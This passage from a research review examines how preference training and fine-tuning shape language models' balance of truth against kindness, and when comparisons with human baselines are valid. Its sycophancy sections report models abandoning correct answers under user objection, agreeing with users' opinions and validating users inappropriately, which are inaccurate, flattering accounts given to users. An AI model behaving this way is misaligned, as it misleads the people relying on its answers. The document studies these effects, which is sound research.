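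PPO and DPO produced similar results except for φ, the balance of truth against kindness that the speaker wants to project. Under PPO, φ moved to about 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, Qwen's φ quickly approached 1 with both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced but still leaned towards truth.

The PPO runs may have agreed because a single reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers in all four, so the standard for a good answer was the same even when the datasets differed. ArmoRM had also been trained on parts of both datasets, which makes the comparison between PPO and DPO less informative. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this overlap and the short training are one reason the methods differed so little.

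The importance of the starting model is also hard to judge. Murthy and colleagues write that the base model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact". But the starting Qwen and Llama models were already instruction-tuned, so they differed in their developers' post-training as well as their pretraining. The SFT pass may then have narrowed these differences, because it taught both models to imitate the same answers. The checkpoints don't cover that pass, so they can't show how much it changed.

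Preference training ran for only one pass, so we also don't know whether the two would eventually have converged. The published error bars show variation across three wordings of the question, not across repeated training runs, so small differences between the curves could be due to chance in a particular run.

### What reward models inherit

Christian and colleagues provide better evidence about pretraining. They studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2, using 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared how the models scored words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

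Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. These are relative differences, since the ten top-scoring words for Llama-based models still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The top ten for Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words.

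The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both in versions that were only pretrained and in instruction-tuned ones. Murthy and colleagues' runs do not include this comparison.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across runs of different sizes, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities.

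Like the cognitive-model results, this shows early movement followed by a lasting difference. The results agree less closely on which language model is kinder. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. But the larger Qwen that Murthy and colleagues tested put more weight on information than Llama did, and generally less on the listener's feelings. Both results can be right, because calling love the greatest thing in the world is quite different from softening a verdict on a cake. They suggest that we shouldn't describe a whole family of language models as warm or blunt from one test.

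A starting language model can therefore influence the result in two ways, as the base of the assistant and as the base of the reward model. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs trained Qwen on scores from a reward model related to the language model they were comparing with Qwen.

### When sycophancy appears

Several papers from late 2026 trace sycophancy through training. None fits φ or ω, so they are only indirectly relevant to the cognitive-model results, but they cover earlier training stages and many more language models.

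In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three language models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. They measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, sided with an opinion the user had expressed, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The last test is the closest to the politeness experiment because it counts emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The table gives the scores as percentages, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

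| Test | Language model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
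| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after SFT came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's rate of siding with the user's opinion from 81.8% to 93.5%.

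SFT had opposite effects on two kinds of sycophancy. It raised the self-image scores by 27 to 35 points but made all three language models less likely to abandon a correct answer. If SFT had the same effects on Murthy and colleagues' language models, they acquired much of their tact before the first checkpoint.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks 30 lines of development through 741 checkpoints. Huang and Cai gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a ready-made verdict, then had the user state the opposite opinion. They used a neutral remark as a control, because an unstable language model may change its answer whatever the user says. One OLMo 3 checkpoint from pretraining changed its answer 46% of the time after the neutral remark, so instability may also explain some of the high scores for pretrained language models in the table.

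The extra switching caused by the user's opinion usually appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, it jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. But in Apertus, a Swiss language model, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Post-training raised it in some models and lowered it in others, by a median of 11 points.

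This fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that the starting language model matters a great deal. But Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a language model gives way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same 8-billion-parameter base. In a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, the user's opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's version.

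The politeness weights are averages, which can hide such differences. Murthy and colleagues pooled the answers from 13 scenes before fitting the weights, so two language models with the same ω could be blunt about different things.

### What preference data add

Preference training had little effect in most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, but it can have a large one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) challenged OLMo 3 7B's correct answers to factual multiple-choice questions. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

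Nothing in the preference data openly rewarded sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none of the 11 in which a user corrected a fact contained sycophantic agreement. The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. Because DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, OLMo 3 apparently learned the large model's tendency to give in along with the qualities that made its answers better.

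Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Training on the original pairs alone produced a switching rate of 35%, while training on the swapped pairs produced 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers had less than half the effect of DPO, which suggests that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the answers themselves. A follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), also found very little sign of sycophancy in the data, even with AI judges and several probes of the network's internal activity.

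Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers rose by only 3.3 points at the same stage. Their test was harder, with users making up to four increasingly forceful objections, some with citations. The rate was already 60.5% after SFT, which may have left less room for an increase. Both groups found a decrease for Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a more varied pool of language models.

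Training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF moved ω in the directions the datasets' descriptions would suggest, but Blank and colleagues show that a model can also learn something from a dataset that nobody would find by reading it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more obvious cause, a human preference for agreement, by using an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three datasets of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

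Much of this preference was reasonable because it came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The modest overall preference in HH-RLHF is consistent with that dataset's modest effect on ω_soc, though agreeing with a claim isn't the same as sparing someone's feelings. The researchers didn't examine UltraFeedback.

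Even a small preference can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then makes the language model agree more. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether agreement rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the answers the starting language model would give. Roughly, agreement becomes more common if agreeable answers score higher on average than the rest. The same reward model could therefore make one language model more sycophantic and another less so, which may help explain the mixed results across language models.

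Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested amplification directly, with an AI judge in place of a human-trained reward model. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with the judge's scoring instructions emphasising the value and once with them favouring its opposite. To emphasise social harmony, they told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

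After 1,000 steps, the language models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised a value and in 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen those values to produce an effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

The gap also grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and almost 3 at the end. Only about a third of the final gap had appeared after a quarter of the training. Murthy and colleagues' finding that values shift mostly at the start may therefore depend on the data and training method. A developer who checked only early checkpoints could miss a slower drift towards agreement.

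## When is a comparison between a language model and people valid?

Fitting a cognitive model always produces weights for truth, usefulness and kindness, even for a speaker who ignored all three. Before comparing a language model's weights with people's, researchers need to show that the weights describe the language model's choices and that it did the same task as the people.

### A helpful guide or an agreeable one?

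A weight can be misleading. Base Mixtral had a λ of 1.00 in every condition of the endorsement task, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it strongly prefers helpfulness. But it endorsed between 63% and 80% of the statements, and the rate was highest when it was instructed to say only true things. Only 30% or 31% of the statements it endorsed were true.

That would be a remarkable disregard for truth if most of the available statements had been true, but only 32% were, while 58% were helpful. These figures come from the base version of LLaMA 2, which endorsed every statement when it answered directly and its instructions favoured helpfulness. Base Mixtral's endorsements were helpful 58% to 62% of the time, close to the share among all statements, so it seems to have agreed to most statements with hardly any regard for whether they were true or useful.

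A simplified test shows how such answers can produce a λ of 1. Suppose a guide considers 100 statements, of which 30 are true and 70 are false. Among both the true and the false statements, 60% raise the tourist's expected reward by 0.7 points compared with silence, and the rest lower it by 0.35. These proportions, and the average gain of 0.28 points, are close to those in the real test. The guide ignores both truth and reward, and endorses three-quarters of the statements of each kind. The table compares the guide's answers with the equations' predictions when β_S is 1 and silence has an honesty score of 0.

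| Kind of statement | Number | Guide endorses | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and helpful | 18 | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| True and unhelpful | 12 | 75% | 73% | 41% |
| False and helpful | 42 | 75% | 27% | 67% |
| False and unhelpful | 28 | 75% | 27% | 41% |
| All | 100 | 75% | 41% | 57% |

An honest speaker would turn down most of the 70 false statements, so a λ of 0 predicts far too few endorsements. A λ of 1 also predicts too few, but it comes closer, and it makes the guide's answers about 59 billion times more probable than a λ of 0 does. No pair of values on Liu and colleagues' grid fits this example better than a λ of 1 and a β_S of 1, so the procedure would return those values, as it did for base Mixtral.

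A much simpler rule, "say yes three times out of four", involves no values but makes the same answers about 30,000 times more probable than a λ of 1 does. The equations for λ have no term for a general tendency to agree, so the estimate of λ includes that tendency. Wu and colleagues' equation for sponsored flights avoids this problem because its α accounts for any general leaning.

The lower limit on β_S hides part of the problem. When β_S is 0, all choices are equally likely whatever the value of λ, so λ is unidentifiable, meaning that every value fits the data equally well. Because the grid started at 1, the procedure treated every speaker as at least somewhat purposeful. β_S was at this limit in 21 of the 36 fits that Liu and colleagues report for the mushroom version of the endorsement task, including all six for GPT-3.5 Turbo and none of the six for GPT-4 Turbo.

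An estimate can still be useful when β_S is 1. GPT-4 had this value when it reasoned under the helpfulness instruction, and 75% of the statements it endorsed were helpful, compared with 58% of all statements in the test. By contrast, LLaMA 2 chat had a λ of 0.85 when it reasoned under neutral instructions, but 31% of the statements it endorsed were true and 56% were helpful, about the same as if it had picked statements at random.

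Liu and colleagues write that the base versions of Mixtral and LLaMA chose helpfulness over honesty, and that RLHF made both more balanced. Mixtral did change, since 76% of the statements its chat version endorsed under neutral instructions, without chain of thought, were true. But the base version's endorsements had mostly depended on neither truth nor helpfulness, so the model became more sensitive to truth rather than less committed to helpfulness. Liu and colleagues left out LLaMA 2's direct answers because it often endorsed everything or nothing, which made the analysis meaningless, and base Mixtral has a milder form of the same problem.

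### Testing the fit

Parameter recovery is a standard way to check whether a fitting procedure gives accurate estimates. Researchers choose values of λ and β_S, simulate a speaker with those values, and fit the equations to the simulated choices. If the procedure works, the estimates will be close to the chosen values. They repeat this across the range of plausible values, with as many simulated choices as the real experiment collected.

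λ is much easier to estimate when the speaker is consistent. For 100 decisions like those in the table, made by a speaker whose true λ is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.06 if β_S is 3, 0.16 if it is 1, and 0.8 if it is 0.2. Since λ only ranges from 0 to 1, the last estimate would be useless. These figures assume that the researchers already know β_S. Estimating it too can only make λ harder to estimate.

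Neither Liu and colleagues nor Murthy and colleagues mention a recovery test when they describe their fitting procedures. Murthy and colleagues need one more, because they estimate φ, α and the three ω weights from choices among only eight phrases. They acknowledge that their complex equations could make it hard to draw robust conclusions about the important parameters. For example, φ affects the speaker's choices only through presentational utility, so when ω_pres is close to 0, almost any value of φ will fit the data.

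The values of α offer some reassurance about consistency. They averaged 3.5 for Anthropic's language models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's, and the paper treats values above 1 as a sign that the utilities influenced the choices. These language models probably chose much less haphazardly than base Mixtral. But 1 isn't a natural boundary, because α multiplies the utilities, so its effect depends on how far apart they are.

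A procedure can pass a recovery test and still be wrong about a real speaker, because the simulated speakers follow the equations by design. Researchers also have to compare the equations with alternatives. Yoon and colleagues did this for people by testing the full politeness model against six simpler versions, but the version that fits people best won't necessarily fit a language model best. Murthy and colleagues report weights only from the full version. Liu and colleagues' Bayes factors compare two hypotheses about λ within the same equations, so they can't show whether different equations would fit better.

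The most useful alternative explanations would involve no trade-off. In the endorsement task, one is that the language model agrees at a fixed rate. In the politeness task, one is that it picks the phrase whose literal meaning best fits the rating, with an added preference for phrases that are common in reviews. If that rule predicted the language model's answers as well as a psychological model with three competing goals, there would be little reason to explain them in terms of goals.

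Another test is whether the psychological model predicts new answers. Murthy and colleagues checked their fitted numbers on held-out answers and found an error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random numbers. Both sets of numbers went into the same equations, along with the language model's own judgments of what each phrase means, so the check doesn't show whether another theory would predict the answers better.

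Even the advantage over random numbers may have less to do with values, because much of it could come from getting α right, whatever the weights on truth and kindness. Murthy and colleagues drew α at random from a distribution with an average of 2, and only about 14% of draws exceed 3.5, the lowest of the three developers' averages. The random speakers were therefore usually less consistent than the language models.

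It is also hard to judge whether 0.03 is a small error. If it is an average over the eight phrases, the predicted probability of a phrase was typically off by about 17 percentage points. But giving all eight phrases the same probability would produce an error of 0.11 for a language model that always gave the same answer, so the equations probably capture some of the pattern in the answers. A harder test would be to predict answers for a rating, a goal or a type of scene that the researchers had left out of the fitting entirely.

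### Does the language model do the same task?

Giving people and language models the same text doesn't guarantee that they do the same task. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 case study by Andrew Lampinen, who re-examined a claim that people handle deeply nested sentences better than language models do. The people had received instructions and considerable training before the test, while the language models were tested without either. When Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have been no better than chance at the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

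Giving a language model the same prompt as people can be an unfair test, and adapting the prompt can make it fairer. Each adaptation still needs checking, because it may itself affect the answers.

People in the endorsement task moved a slider, while language models repeatedly chose between speaking and staying silent. This difference may matter less than it seems. *The importance of being earnest* (Cremers, Fricke and Onea, 2022) compared ways of asking people to judge statements and found that the response options made no difference to the results, but the wording of the question strongly affected how sensitive people's judgments were to anything beyond literal truth.

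A language model's rate of agreement also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for LLaMA 2, 0.7 for Mixtral and 1 for the GPT models, following published settings for each. A model that gives a one-word answer and chooses to speak 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would speak 64% of the time at 0.7 and 98% of the time at 0.1. People who answer with a slider have no such setting. β_S can also rise when the temperature falls, so a difference in β_S between LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 may partly reflect their different temperatures.

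When fewer than 40% of a language model's answers were usable, Liu and colleagues added the beginning of an answer to the prompt. In the free-choice task, they started base LLaMA 2's reasoning with "The tourist is presented", which is how more than 80% of the chat version's answers began. This gave the base version part of the chat version's typical response, which could make the two look more alike than they are, though Liu and colleagues describe such changes as minor.

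Under neutral instructions without chain of thought, only 43% of base Mixtral's answers in the endorsement task were usable. The rest were discarded, and 75% of the usable answers endorsed the statement. The rate across all answers could be anywhere from 32%, if every discarded answer meant silence, to 89%, if every one meant endorsement. Human participants using a slider can't give an unreadable answer, so this uncertainty affects only the language model's side of the comparison. Murthy and colleagues had fewer invalid answers, and used GPT-4o to work out which option the language model had meant.

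Language models can favour an option because of its position. Both research groups shuffled parts of their questions, but Liu and colleagues' published endorsement question always puts speaking first ("Would you say this or stay silent?"). A language model that favours the first option would seem more willing to speak, which could again raise the helpfulness estimated from the equations.

Murthy and colleagues found that five stars covered the meanings of the phrases better than the original scale of hearts did. That is a good reason to prefer stars, but it doesn't show how people would have answered on the new scale. The same applies to the houses and restaurant meals that Liu and colleagues used. Testing a new group of people on the adapted version would settle the question for a small part of the cost of the research.

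Other questions in the same session can affect a comparison between people and a language model. Each person in Yoon and colleagues' experiment read 12 scenes with different goals. Someone who has just been asked to be kind may answer differently when the next scene calls for accurate feedback, because the contrast makes the purpose of the experiment clearer. This contrast is missing when a language model answers each question in a new conversation. To match the conditions, researchers could give the model all 12 scenes in one conversation or show each person only one.

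### Published questions and hidden probabilities

Murthy and colleagues used the scenes about poems and cakes, which have been public since 2020. Language models may have seen these scenes during training, along with the finding that people say "wasn't terrible" about terrible work. A model that gives this answer might be repeating the published result instead of weighing truth against kindness. Changing hearts to stars makes exact recall less likely, but a model could still recognise the scene.

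Testing a language model on both published and new material can help show whether it is relying on memory. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested word prediction on sentences that had been public since 2018 and on news articles from a single week in March 2023, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. A politeness experiment could mix the published scenes with new ones, such as scenes about a friend's podcast or garden. If a language model matched people only on the published scenes, memory would be the likely explanation. Shuffling the taste scores in the mushroom game also helps because it creates unpublished patches, though the story stays the same.

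Hu and Levy mainly studied a different problem. Asking a language model about language may not reveal what it has learned. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and researchers with access can read those probabilities directly. For example, they can check whether "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They can also quote the same words to the model and ask it which word is most likely to come next. A perfectly consistent language model would give the same probabilities both ways.

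Hu and Levy tested six language models by asking them questions about language and by directly measuring the probabilities they assigned to words. Direct measurement generally gave better or similar results, and the models' answers matched it less well the more the question differed from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question correctly isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested.

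In the politeness research, this problem could affect the separate yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase fits a rating. A language model could understand "not terrible" in ordinary text and still answer those questions badly, and its mistakes would also affect ω and φ.

Direct probabilities aren't necessarily the better measure, because how an assistant answers questions matters more to someone asking about their poem. Developers also often keep the probabilities private. For example, OpenAI removed the ability to look up the probability of any chosen word in one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. With open language models, researchers can measure both the probabilities and the answers, and a difference between them would be informative.

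### Fifty answers are not fifty people

Murthy and colleagues asked each language model 52 times whether a phrase fitted a rating, to match the 51 people in the original study. The people's answers vary because they have different ideas of what "not terrible" means. A language model's 52 answers all come from one network, and vary because the questions mention different names and creations and because the software picks words partly at random. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of that network's answers to those questions, but isn't equivalent to adding participants.

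Very large Bayes factors are hard to interpret when a model's answers aren't independent. In the free-choice task, Liu and colleagues calculated that Mixtral Instruct's answers were 10¹⁸⁰ times more probable if chain of thought raised λ than if it had no effect. The calculation treats every answer as separate evidence, but thirty answers to the same patch can all reflect one quirk of the prompt, and further answers would reflect it too. Varying the wording gives more independent evidence. Murthy and colleagues did this by averaging over three versions of each question.

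Human weights have the opposite problem, because they summarise many people who may differ. Suppose that half the guides in the earlier example, choosing among the same four statements, had a λ of 0 and the other half had a λ of 1. About 29% of all their statements would be the exaggeration "Spotted is +2" and 25% would be the useless truth "Red is 0". No single λ predicts both percentages, because the exaggeration almost disappears at 0.2 and the useless truth almost disappears at 0.8. A human λ in the middle of the range could therefore describe typical people, or a mixture of people who say only true things and people who readily say false ones. Fitting λ to each person separately would distinguish these two cases, provided each person made enough choices.

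### Which people?

The human baseline for politeness comes from paid online workers in the United States. They are a reasonable sample for testing a theory of how goals compete, but a much weaker standard for language models whose training text and users come from many countries.

Yoon and colleagues expected two parts of their model to vary with culture. One is how much a listener values each rating, which rises in equal steps in their equations. The other is how kind listeners expect speakers to be before hearing them speak. In the equations, listeners initially consider every balance of truth and kindness equally likely.

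These expectations can change what a compliment means. Suppose Bob thinks that purely kind speakers always call a poem amazing, while purely informative ones say so only when it deserves three hearts. Before he hears any feedback, he gives each of the four possible ratings a 25% probability. If he expects 10% of speakers to be purely kind and the rest purely informative, hearing "amazing" raises the probability that his poem deserves three hearts to 77%. If he expects half of them to be kind, it rises to 40%, and if he expects 90%, to only 27%. Calling a bad poem amazing is therefore much more misleading in some communities than in others. If the equations were based on the wrong expectations, they would give the wrong values for what speakers gain and lose by praising, and the fitted weights would be wrong too.

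Some differences may come from social norms rather than goals. Yoon and colleagues note that the linguist Sachiko Ide explains politeness by such norms. Ide argued that speakers of Japanese often choose honorific forms because the situation and people's relative positions call for them, rather than as a strategy towards a particular listener. A weight on kindness would poorly describe someone following such a rule. A language model could match American participants closely and still be rude by the standards of other users, or differ from the participants because it learned a convention they don't share.

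### What matching choices can show: the case of Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model built to match human choices. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur is an alternative to psychologists' equations for predicting people's choices, whereas research on conversational values fits such equations to language models.

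For participants whose answers were not in the training data, Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published log-likelihoods.) Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments. It also predicted people better than those models did when the researchers replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that had two.

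Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics object that its success at predicting people's choices could have come from a different process than the one people use. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University removed crucial information from the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, leaving out the instructions in one version and the context in another. Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did.

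Centaur can beat the cognitive models even without the task instructions, and a system that doesn't know what the task is can't be solving it the way a person does. One possible explanation for its success is that people's earlier choices help to predict their later ones, for example because people tend to repeat themselves. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also argues that Centaur may be using a shortcut. The experiment with missing instructions doesn't prove that Centaur ignores instructions when it has them, but it does show that beating the cognitive models is weak evidence of understanding.

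*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely enough, and that it behaves wildly implausibly under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. It also argues that even perfect prediction wouldn't explain anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions the inference that a model that reproduces people's behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it.

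Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones is fairly easy, so they also had Centaur play whole experiments, seeing its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one game it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much. They also tested it on predicting other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the players were people, but only 35% when they were artificial agents. Human participants had also predicted people better than agents. These results are hard to explain by repetition alone. But the researchers kept the instructions in these tests, so the results don't fully answer the criticism from the Zhejiang experiment.

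The language models in the studies of conversational values were not trained specifically on the experiments, so a match with people is more surprising than it is for Centaur, unless their training data included the published results. Researchers could still adapt a simple control from the Zhejiang experiment by deleting the taste scores from the mushroom game, or the rating from the scene about Bob's poem, and asking the same question. If a model's answers reflect a trade-off between truth and kindness, they should change a great deal, because the prompt no longer contains the truth. If the model kept choosing "wasn't terrible" about as often as before, the weights fitted to its answers would mostly describe which phrases it tends to choose.

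Reversing a goal would be an even stricter test. The tourist could be collecting mushrooms for a contest to find the worst-tasting one. A helpful guide should then recommend the blue striped mushroom, even though nearly all the text about guides and tourists in the language model's training data would favour a better-tasting one.

### How the researchers defend the comparison

Liu and colleagues accept that a controlled experiment can't guarantee anything about ordinary conversation, and reply that experiments on people have the same limitation. Yoon and colleagues make a similar concession about their eight phrases, but point out that participants still responded to the social pressures that earlier theories of politeness describe. This is a fair defence of simple experiments, but a less convincing defence of comparing people with language models, because a simplification can affect the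 two differently. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem, and call all such comparisons "fraught" because people's social and physical experience is so different from that of language models.

Murthy and colleagues reply that human behavioural studies support the goals in their equations. They present the equations as a tool for tracking changes in language models, with human data mainly as a reference point.

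Much of the evidence can be valid even if the human baselines are flawed. If the same language model gets the same questions before and after a stage of training, it doesn't matter whether hearts and stars mean the same to people, or whether Mechanical Turk workers are typical, though training may also change how the model understands the questions. A claim such as "training on UltraFeedback raised ω_inf" is valid only if the equations fit and the model's choices aren't random. Comparing models with people, as in "goal prompts shift language models more than people", also requires matched instructions, a suitable human sample and a common scale.

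### What a sound study would report

Few of the missing checks are expensive, and researchers could do several of them with data they already have.

- **Raw choices beside the weights.** For an endorsement task, this means the share of all available statements that are true or helpful, as well as the share of endorsed ones.
- **A recovery test.** It should use the same number of choices as the experiment and include speakers who choose almost at random. If an estimate lies at the edge of the permitted range, the researchers should widen the range and fit it again.
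- **At least one rival without values.** A fixed rate of agreement and a preference for common phrases are the obvious candidates, and both should face the same held-out answers as the main equations.
- **Every difference between the human and machine versions.** This includes temperature, added prompt text and the number of unusable answers, with the highest and lowest results those answers could have produced.
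- **New people in the adapted task.** They should see the same scale, options and instructions as the language models, and the report should say where they live and what language they used.
- **New scenes and several wordings.** Error bars should reflect how much the weights vary across these, since extra samples from a single prompt will shrink the error bars without making the conclusion more general.
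- **A version with the crucial information missing.** If the fitted weights barely change when the language model no longer knows the rating or the taste scores, they aren't measuring a trade-off with truth.

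## Does a human-like weighting show that the language model holds the value?

Suppose a study avoids the statistical faults described above and finds that a language model weighs truth and kindness just as people do. To conclude that the model holds those values, we would have to make three inferences.

| Inference | Evidence needed | Evidence so far for conversational values |
|---|---|---|
| From choices to a fitted weight | The equations predict the choices better than rival explanations that involve no values | A check on held-out answers, but no comparison with such rivals |
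| From the weight to a stable disposition | A weight estimated in one situation predicts choices on new topics, in new wordings and in new conversations | GPT-4 Turbo's λ was the same for mushrooms, houses and meals when it had permission to lie, but GPT-4's was not |
| From the disposition to an internal cause | Changing something inside the network changes the weight, while the language model still understands the situation | None for λ, ω or φ |

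The second inference would establish that the model has internalised the value in the predictive sense, and the third that it has done so in the causal sense. Whether the third is necessary depends partly on what we take a value to be.

### Is predicting behaviour enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute desires to a system without finding them inside it. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, if taking this stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, there is no further question about whether the system really has the desire. On this view, a language model would value truth if a weight on truth predicted what it said about mushrooms, cakes and job references, whatever was happening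 inside the network.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested a modest version of this idea. They had language models from four families choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. The options differed on four qualities, such as efficacy and safety, each rated low, medium or high. They fitted a weight to each quality and used the weights to predict the models' choices on new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, and a rule that weighted every quality equally was 11% less accurate. When they replaced one quality of the drugs with the symmetry of the packaging, the symmetry almost never appeared to drive a choice.

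Freedman and Toni interpret this as evidence of "superficial belief", drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that what someone believes depends on stable patterns in their outward behaviour. They limit the claim to these simple decisions. They also fitted separate weights for drugs, policies and software, so the results don't show that a language model that puts safety first in one area will do so in another. Dennett's criterion requires that kind of consistency across areas.

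Research on other preferences gives mixed evidence that a language model's preferences affect a broad range of its behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that language models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, and had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. We would normally expect someone who wants an outcome to try harder to get it.

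### Imitation and role-play

A language model could make human-like choices because it has learned to continue text as people would. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found, including some of the most striking ones. But people avoid boring work and write about disliking it, so imitation could still explain why a model prefers shorter tedious tasks to longer ones.

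A language model could hold a value that it learned by imitation. Children copy their parents' manners long before they understand them, and we still call some of them kind when they grow up. The objection that the model is only imitating matters more when imitating and valuing would lead to different choices, as in the contest for the worst-tasting mushroom.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest instead that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In a game of twenty questions, a language model doesn't have to settle on an object, as a person would. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may reveal a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this account, a commitment to honesty in the mushroom game belongs to the guide and not to the model playing it, much as a villain's cruelty doesn't belong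 to the actor.

The experiments do little to exclude the possibility that a model shows a human-like weighting without holding the value. In one of their three questions, Murthy and colleagues ask what one character would say to another, and a dishonest person could answer that accurately about an honest speaker. Most of their published weights are based partly on answers to this question. The human baseline has the same weakness, because participants chose what a character named Ann would say rather than what they would say themselves.

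Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the network and tested whether they changed with the character the model was playing. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how much each language model favoured each task. They then found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted the scores. In Gemma, pushing the activity along this direction for one task and against it for the other changed the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. In Qwen, the researchers could use the direction to predict choices but not to control them.

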